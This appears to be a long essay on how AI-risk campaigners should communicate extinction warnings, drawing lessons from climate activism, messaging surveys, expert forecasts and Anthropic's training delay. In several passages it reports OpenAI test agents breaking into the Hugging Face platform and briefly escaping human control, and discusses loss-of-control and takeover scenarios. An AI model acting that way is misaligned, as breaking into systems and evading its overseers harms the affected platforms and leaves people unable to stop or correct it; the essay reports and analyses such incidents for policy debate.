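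An exaggeration does AI safety groups more damage if their opponents find it before the groups admit it. The strongest objection is that opponents will exploit any admission, and these opponents are rich. According to Transformer, a network of political funds called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry. But people with that much money can find an exaggeration without an admission. Correcting another campaigner's wrong number should also be easier than condemning violence, which Stop AI and PauseAI both did quickly after OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had reportedly made.

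### A danger and something to do about it

The climate experiments give some support to the health researchers' advice to pair a threat with a response that people believe will work. Extinction Rebellion (XR) was better at getting noticed than at giving people that belief. *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024) found that the April 2019 protests had minimal effects on whether people thought ordinary citizens could bring about change.

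On its website, ControlAI follows its warning with the line "We can prevent this risk by prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI". This proposal is clear and matches the size of the danger, but many people will doubt that governments could agree on a worldwide ban or enforce it. Smaller measures are easier to imagine but can look far too weak.

In his essay for MIRI, Soares discusses SB 1047, a Californian bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand rules strong enough to prevent it. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law, but Soares thought politicians had taken it for an ordinary attempt to regulate an industry, because people who really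 expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. He admits that the outcome fits both explanations.

The lesson about adaptation offers a partial solution. Al Gore wrote in 1992 that believing people can adapt to almost anything is "a kind of laziness", and the essayist thinks this attitude delayed help to many of the places that needed it most. AI governance researchers at GovAI likewise argue that controlling development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies should also prepare to limit the harm. Preparing gives people useful work to do, such as protecting hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks, even if countries never agree on a treaty. Campaigners who expect extinction can fairly answer that adaptation would not help if everyone died.

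The essayist also doubts that a disaster alone would bring the action campaigners want. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not lead to action in proportion to the climate problem. Drawing on the writer Roman Krznaric, the essayist argues that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready-made ideas. By this account, AI governance has plenty of proposals but no broad movement, so even a break-in at the platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was unlikely to bring robust regulation by itself.

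### Jobs, children and extinction

According to the essayist, climate campaigners spent years treating everyday concerns as less important, then found that personal arguments got people to care. The essay cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people were worried about job loss and 27% about rogue AI, the lowest-ranked concern. At a UN meeting on AI governance, a call for action on AI's effects on children got the loudest applause.

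In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues from the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations argue that warnings of extinction run into three psychological barriers. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore recommend that campaigners start with concerns about jobs and children, and use the resulting pressure to win rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They point out that separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy eventually merged into a lasting political agenda called "the environment".

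An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages and chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked lowest.

The ranking is probably fairly precise, because each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). But the method only compares messages with one another, so some theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people to act. The test had no control group and did not check whether anyone signed a petition. People in the team's own focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but they rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action and often thought it was up to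 them to retrain.

The psychological explanation also lacks direct experimental support in the case of AI, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge. Other polls they cite found that around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, about the same as the 57% in their own survey who were concerned about its effect on jobs. The paper's abstract overstates the main result. It describes existential risk as the worst theme "across all demographics", but the detailed results put it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. *Messages, frames and messengers* repeats the abstract's claim.

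Campaigners do not have to choose between existential risk and present harms, however. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw news headlines. Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This gives little support to critics who fear that talk of extinction distracts the public. Participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe throughout, which gives some support to campaigners who think people care more about present harms.

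The weakest part of the strategy is the plan to move people from worrying about jobs to worrying about extinction. One reader of Transformer objected that losing control of AI, where a system acts against the people overseeing it, is not an extension of job displacement. Retraining grants would satisfy many people who fear unemployment but would do nothing about such a system. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign about chatbots and children could likewise end with age limits, and say that campaigners would have to link it deliberately to wider safety rules. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, opposes trying to recruit the public at all. He expects a popular movement to escape its founders' control and, as Transformer quotes him, to "muddy the policy conversation" with unworkable proposals. People who worry about copyright, data centres and superintelligence also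 do not yet share a measurable aim like the one that held the climate movement's varied groups together, which was to slow and reverse warming.

### The case for speaking bluntly

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction is too abstract to mobilise the public. CUSP's *A New Climate Movement?*, a study of XR's activists, reports that climate change was widely considered too abstract and scientific for mass protest before it went to the top of the British news agenda in autumn 2018. Careful scientists had been publishing warnings for decades by then.

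Kenward and Brick found that 9% of a nationally representative sample had heard of XR before it blocked central London in April 2019, and 50% had afterwards. In separate polling, the share of people who named the environment among the country's three most important issues rose from about 17% to 27%. Concern about the environment also increased slightly, with no sign that the public had become more divided about it. They did not find major growth in collective mobilisation or better environmental policy. XR collected the data and Kenward had taken part in the protests, but he and Brick registered most of their hypotheses before testing them. Later research on disruption has had similar results, including Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, which reports preliminary results from tests of news articles about British protests.

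This is good evidence that polite, expert-led campaigning can miss out on a lot of public attention. It doesn't show that exaggeration attracted the attention, because Extinction Rebellion had also blocked traffic at five road junctions for ten days. In one of Kenward and Brick's experiments, the video that most increased support for disruption showed an activist explaining their reasons for taking part, in language chosen to appeal to the political centre.

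Soares offers evidence from AI. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals about their book, and five praised it strongly. He acknowledges that this evidence is partly filtered, since most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. He also surveyed the audience before and after a talk he gave at Harvard in March 2026. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs.

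The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their average risk estimate beforehand was ten times the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The audience survey had no comparison group and no question about whether anyone intended to act. Still, it suggests that a frank speaker need not drive away curious newcomers, at least when a moderator also raises objections, as one did at Harvard.

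García Martínez has the most useful evidence, because she asked people to commit themselves in public. One in three of the lawmakers she met signed a statement about extinction, which others had told ControlAI would never happen. By the end of 2025, ControlAI had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and had over 110 British lawmakers in its coalition. These lawmakers were willing to take a meeting, and some may have signed mainly because they wanted regulation. But the statement they supported described extinction as a risk, so ControlAI had been blunt about the subject without claiming to know the outcome.

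Campaigners who defend categorical slogans reasonably fear that nobody will notice a hedged warning. Hinton and others had given double-digit probabilities for years without causing much alarm outside the field. But then Coxon's warning of what "could" happen and Hubinger's estimate of "over 10%" reached millions of people. Axios found that the public heard the figure as a safety alarm, since hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Coxon had just resigned and Hubinger still worked for the company, which probably mattered more than their wording. Campaigners with neither credential cannot count on the same attention, but saying "will" would not give them one.

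### Honest certainty and certainty for effect

In a 2024 account of its communications strategy, MIRI describes its approach as "simply telling the truth as we know it". It also says it chose this style because it seemed to have the best chance of success. Someone can honestly believe a claim and also expect it to persuade. Both reasons favor the same message unless one of them changes. If the evidence weakens, someone who was certain because of it should become less certain, even if the message still persuades people.

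A person who privately puts the risk at 10% but writes "AI will kill us all" on a poster is deceiving people for their own good, and so is someone who privately expects extinction but publicly mentions only smaller dangers. Soares recalls urging AI policy people to speak their minds to an elected official at a dinner. The boldest suggested that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with a worry about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. MIRI believes that many organisations hold back in this way.

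According to Burckhardt, in *Talking to Zion Lights*, XR coached Lights to break down in tears in her interview with Andrew Neil, because people needed to see crying mothers. This is a second-hand account from a sympathetic interviewer. If it is right, XR prepared her to show emotion, but she needed a source to cite.

People who are sincerely certain may still be wrong. In a comment on MIRI's strategy, one critic praised its candour but put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, while several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80%. The critic's main complaint was that MIRI rarely makes new predictions that can be checked before the catastrophe. A defender replied that an endpoint can be easier to forecast than the path to it, just as the climate of 2100 can be easier to forecast than next month's weather. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who forecasts the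 climate of 2100 also has a forecast for 2040. Campaigners who are nearly certain of catastrophe should therefore tell the public something about what they expect to see first.

### Rewriting "AI will kill us all"

Stop AI's poster, "AI WILL KILL US ALL", would not last long in an interview like the one Neil gave Lights. He asked her, "What's the scientific basis for these claims", in the wording quoted in Hot Air's *Former Extinction Rebellion spokesperson* (2023). No survey or experiment supports "will", so that word has to become "could". "AI" should become "superintelligent AI", because the experts whom a campaigner would cite are mostly worried about systems that nobody has built. The poster also needs a demand, since Lights had no answer when Neil asked how to reach XR's target. The result is:

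"Superintelligent AI could kill us all. Ban it until it's safe."

If an interviewer asks for the scientific basis, the campaigner can cite the 2023 statement, Hubinger's estimate and the survey of researchers, whose median was 5%. If a good interviewer then objects that these are all opinions, the campaigner should agree at once and add that a 5% chance of such an outcome would be unacceptable in any other industry. If the interviewer asks when it will happen, the campaigner has no date to defend, because the slogan doesn't give one. If the interviewer says that the campaign is frightening children, the campaigner can reply that children also learn from the slogan's second sentence that adults can prevent the outcome.

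People will next ask what "safe" means. García Martínez compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show they are safe before the public uses them, and cites a YouGov poll in which 87% of Britons wanted the same for AI. The comparison is easy to follow, but nobody yet knows how to test whether a superintelligence is safe, as engineers can with a bridge. For supporters of the ban, the lack of such a test is a reason to impose it.

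The hardest question is probably about China. J.D. Vance, the US vice-president, raised it when an interviewer asked about pausing AI, and said he did not know the answer. The essayist's lesson is that climate advocates gave up on China too early. Although China helped wreck the Copenhagen summit, it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. That is a reason to attempt negotiations, but China gained an export industry from solar power and would gain nothing similar from a ban on superintelligence. Campaigners can say that the ban has to be international and that superintelligence would kill other countries' citizens too, but nobody knows whether China would agree.

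The new version has significant drawbacks. It has eleven words instead of five, and many passers-by won't know one of them. "Could" also applies to asteroids and pandemics, so readers can agree with the poster and walk on. The wording places the danger in the future, which makes it easier to put off. It also relies on experts, some of whom run the companies the protesters are trying to stop. But sounding more certain brought little benefit in the climate experiments, and a volunteer can defend every word of the new version without special training.

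Saying "could" would also misrepresent Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the word is far too weak. A poster that accurately stated their view would say that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with today's methods, it would almost certainly kill us all. A hostile interviewer would then be justified in spending the whole programme challenging "almost certainly".

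## Where the comparison between climate and AI fails

When Andrew Neil questioned Extinction Rebellion's predicted death toll, he could compare it with the IPCC's findings. An interviewer testing a forecast of AI catastrophe has nothing equivalent, because no scientific body has agreed on a probability. Several other differences affect which climate lessons AI campaigners can use. An uncontrolled AI might make partial success impossible, AI companies are among those giving the warning, and a few of them could make the decisive choices within years.

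### No agreed assessment to check against

The nearest counterpart to the IPCC is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025. Its first report describes its task as documenting where scientists agree and disagree, without prescribing policy. In September 2026, its 40 members published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The members do not predict a severe loss of control, but they do not take their uncertainty about it as evidence that AI will stay controllable. A campaigner can quote this to someone who calls the danger imaginary, but it does not support the claim that "AI will kill us all".

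Surveys of researchers produce probability estimates, but the estimates vary widely. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, which is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. Yet *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Individual estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from under 0.01%, from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The IPCC would call the first "exceptionally unlikely" and the second "virtually certain". With so little agreement, it would probably report low confidence and give no likelihood.

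The 2023 survey may also have put off sceptics. Its organisers invited about 20,000 researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed the existential-risk point of view. According to Kestin and Soares, 2,778 researchers, about 14% of those invited, took part. If many others declined for Dietterich's reason, the published estimates are too high.

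O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, did not ask for probabilities because they think such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In mid-2024 they instead asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. This is weaker evidence of indifference to that risk than it seems, because even the most common answer, malicious use, drew only 10.6%. A researcher can also give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud. The analysis included only about 4% of the researchers they invited, so their sample may be no more representative than the one they criticise.

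Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives experts' forecasts, from a survey in May and June 2026, of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts considered two scenarios for 2030, a slow one in which AI is only a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Median forecast, slow progress | Median forecast, rapid progress |
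|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A campaigner who quotes the 10% without saying that it assumes rapid progress leaves out a condition, as Hallam did with 4°C of warming. The figures also cover disasters far smaller than extinction, so the same experts should give extinction a lower probability. Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, which is well above their estimates.

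Extinction is within the range of expert opinion on AI, whereas no published research supported Hallam's six billion climate deaths. This difference helps AI campaigners less than it seems to, because the AI figures are opinions, while climate projections come from models that researchers can test against past temperatures and harvests. Hallam could also cite the opinions of eminent scientists, and if somebody had surveyed climate scientists in 2019, some might well have given billions of deaths a small probability. AI campaigners have answers from thousands of researchers instead of a few remarks in interviews, so they can say that many researchers think AI could kill everyone, but not that science predicts it.

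AI researchers also disagree about how the disaster would happen, while climate scientists agree on why the planet is warming. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) doubts that AI can keep improving itself without people. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another. He accepts that many of AI's new proofs are correct, but expects people to keep supplying the major new ideas in AI research. His argument counts against an intelligence explosion, but less against loss of control in general, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without first redesigning themselves.

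There is no agreed assessment of AI risk, so critics can seldom refute an AI slogan by checking its source, as Myles Allen could with the "twelve years". This makes it more important than it is for climate that campaigners state the uncertainty in the warning itself, because someone who hears that AI "will" kill everyone has no report in which to look up the range of estimates.

### When there may be no partial success

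*Notes from the other existential risk* describes how climate advocates now respond to a missed target with messages such as "every fraction of a degree matters". This is accurate because a world that fails to stop warming at 1.5°C can still stop it at 1.7°C. If people lose control of an AI far more capable than they are, they may not have a slightly worse target to fall back on. In the most severe scenarios, they can never regain control.

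Many harms from AI do come in degrees. In Forecasting Research's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The experts also expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. Preventing some of these crimes is worthwhile even if others succeed.

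Loss of control can also be partial. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines it as people no longer being able to reliably steer, restrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own. By that definition, OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents for a while in the summer of 2026, before people stopped them. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected such incidents to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Others were less hopeful, and the Panel warns that stopping one incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable systems.

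Climate change has thresholds, such as the possible loss of the Greenland ice sheet. But the sea would then rise slowly enough for people to move, and further emissions cuts would still prevent other damage. A threshold in AI would be different if crossing it took away people's ability to respond.

The closest AI equivalent to a fraction of a degree is a percentage point of risk. Reducing the chance that AI kills all eight billion people from 10% to 9% would prevent 80 million expected deaths, even though either everyone would die or nobody would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) likewise rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices could make the risks very small.

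This is a good answer to someone who thinks action is pointless, but it is harder to use in a campaign, because nobody can observe the probability of an AI catastrophe going down the way scientists can measure emissions and temperature. It also works only before a catastrophe. A permanent loss of control over AI would leave nothing to campaign for, whereas climate campaigners can still say that every fraction of a degree matters after the world misses a target.

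The case against climate deadlines is therefore weaker for AI. Kate Marvel could say that climate change was a slope and not a cliff, but nobody knows enough to say that about superintelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the last chance to act ends when somebody builds it. "Before anyone builds it" describes that limit accurately, and replacing it with a year would add a forecast that their argument does not depend on.

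### Companies that warn about their own product

For decades, oil companies such as Exxon publicly cast doubt on climate science that their own researchers had helped to confirm, so campaigners had to persuade people that the danger was real despite a rich industry's denials. AI campaigners can instead quote industry leaders in support of slowing down. Sam Altman said after the Hugging Face break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models.

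This makes it harder for a politician to dismiss the danger as science fiction, but it also changes what campaigners can accuse the industry of. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Security Council that month that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions, and say they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Climate campaigners accused oil companies of lying about the danger, whereas Bengio accuses AI companies of carrying on despite admitting it.

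Developers also try to influence how other people talk about the risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) urged people to avoid "doomerism", in which he includes both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI. He complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became prominent and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Michael Mann says similar things about climate doomists. Amodei may be right about the tone of the AI warnings, but unlike Mann, he runs a company in the industry the warnings are about, so he has a financial interest in which actions people regard as extreme.

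In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf adds in a shorter version, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He also rejects Amodei's comparison between METR's independent monitoring of Anthropic and bank supervision, because bank regulators have government penalties behind them. These objections would hold even if Amodei were entirely sincere. They support public regulation but do not show that the danger is exaggerated.

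### Anthropic's six-week delay

The share sale went ahead in November and raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). On 30 November, eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage included in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

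*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Someone who thinks that safety talk is advertising could cite the rise, but investors may have had other reasons to buy. Rumours that Anthropic had not confirmed had spread over the weekend, claiming that it had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption.

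The time gained is a better test than the share price. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

Anthropic is also experimenting with a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which Lifland thinks would gain about two months.

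The two men disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He thinks this would probably require an international agreement, and he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations.

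AI campaigners can welcome the delay and still say that it is far too short, but they have less to judge it by than climate campaigners do. Anyone can compare an oil company's promises with its emissions in tonnes, but the estimate of two to three days comes from one small group's model of how AI will develop.

### Few companies and little time

SR15 described a path to net zero emissions by about 2050. AI may leave governments much less time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. He expects AI could change just as much in the several years the US Congress can take to pass a law.

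A wrong date is riskier for a campaigner when the deadline is close. Politicians who said in 2018 that the world had twelve years left could expect to have moved on by 2030. Someone who says in 2026 that AI will kill everyone by 2028 will probably face the same interviewers when the date passes. A close deadline also makes it harder to follow the advice to start with jobs and children and then build a broad movement.

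AI campaigners have fewer people to persuade than climate campaigners do. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that climate change has billions of emitters, while advanced AI depends on a handful of companies and perhaps one or two dozen states. Governments can act quickly on a few companies. In June 2026, Forecasting Research reports, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models with a single export-control directive. No government could end the use of coal with one directive. Just before the suspension, the experts Forecasting Research surveyed saw an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

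Having few actors does not guarantee cooperation. Axios describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by continuing, no matter what the others do, although all would be better off if all slowed down. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, signed a petition for a slowdown and wrote that companies must coordinate "to survive". Countries face a similar dilemma over climate, but partial cooperation achieves more with emissions than with AI. If nine out of ten equally large emitters stop, the world avoids about nine-tenths of the CO2 they would have added. But if one of ten AI companies continues and builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, the other nine will only have gained time by stopping.

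The case for copying the climate movement's methods of mass persuasion is weaker when AI campaigners need to influence a few chief executives and heads of government. The climate experiments measured how messages affect ordinary people on average, so these campaigners could learn more from ControlAI's meetings with lawmakers. Public pressure still gives politicians a reason to act, but a small change in average opinion matters less if one company can ignore it.

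### Giving up the benefits of AI

Climate campaigners ask people to replace fossil fuels with other sources of energy, while AI campaigners ask companies not to build superintelligence. The AI request is simpler to carry out. Zion Lights could not explain how Britain would replace its gas boilers in six years, but a company that decides not to train a model does not have to replace anything. However, fewer businesses stand to gain from the AI request. Makers of solar panels profit from climate policy, but nobody has a comparable product to sell if companies stop developing superintelligence.

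Restraining AI could mean losing the good it might do. *Notes from the other existential risk* remarks that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right, even a one-year delay would bring cures too late for many patients. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or were in balance with them, while only 9% thought the risks were greater.

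These expected benefits make a categorical warning more tempting. If AI will certainly kill everyone, no cure could make up for it, so campaigners have to discuss the patients waiting for cures only if they put the risk lower, at 5% or 10% for example. They can fairly answer that a ban until AI is safe would postpone the cures rather than cancel them, and that companies could keep working on specialised medical AI in the meantime, but patients who cannot wait have good reason to find that answer inadequate.

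### What the public believes, and whether despair matters

Much of the public may need less persuading than researchers to forgo these benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues compare their survey of researchers with a 2023 survey of the public by Britain's Office for National Statistics. Among the public, 36% did not expect AI to have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. The risks outweighed the benefits for 28% of the public, about three times the share of researchers. But the public seems to expect fewer disasters than experts do. In the 2026 survey by Forecasting Research, the public gave the major harm event a 35% chance, while experts gave it 62%.

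The comparison is rough because the surveys covered different countries and years, but it suggests that many people dislike AI because they expect little good from it, and may not believe it could kill them. Climate campaigners often had the opposite difficulty. In the 63-country experiment, most people already believed in climate change, but most messages did little to increase their support for climate policies. If the British answers are typical, AI campaigners can spend less effort arguing that people could live without superintelligence and more explaining why it might be dangerous.

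Mann worries about despair because climate policy needs broad public support. With AI, a fatalistic public would do less direct damage, since no household can make superintelligence safer by changing its habits. Fatalism would still weaken political pressure and protests, because people who think it is too late have little reason to join a protest like the one outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Nolan reports that more than 100 people gathered there to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI.

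Despair among the few people who make the decisions could matter much more. Jacob Coxon said researchers who see the danger keep working because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Someone who thinks this way may fear AI and still help build it, just as climate doomists can help polluters without denying the danger.

Amodei is not a fatalist about AI. He thinks people can make it safe, and his company has slowed down a little. But in *The Adolescence of Technology* he calls the belief that doom is inevitable "self-fulfilling", and the belief that a pause is infeasible can be too. If every company is sure that the others will not stop, none will try to, and they will all appear to have been right.
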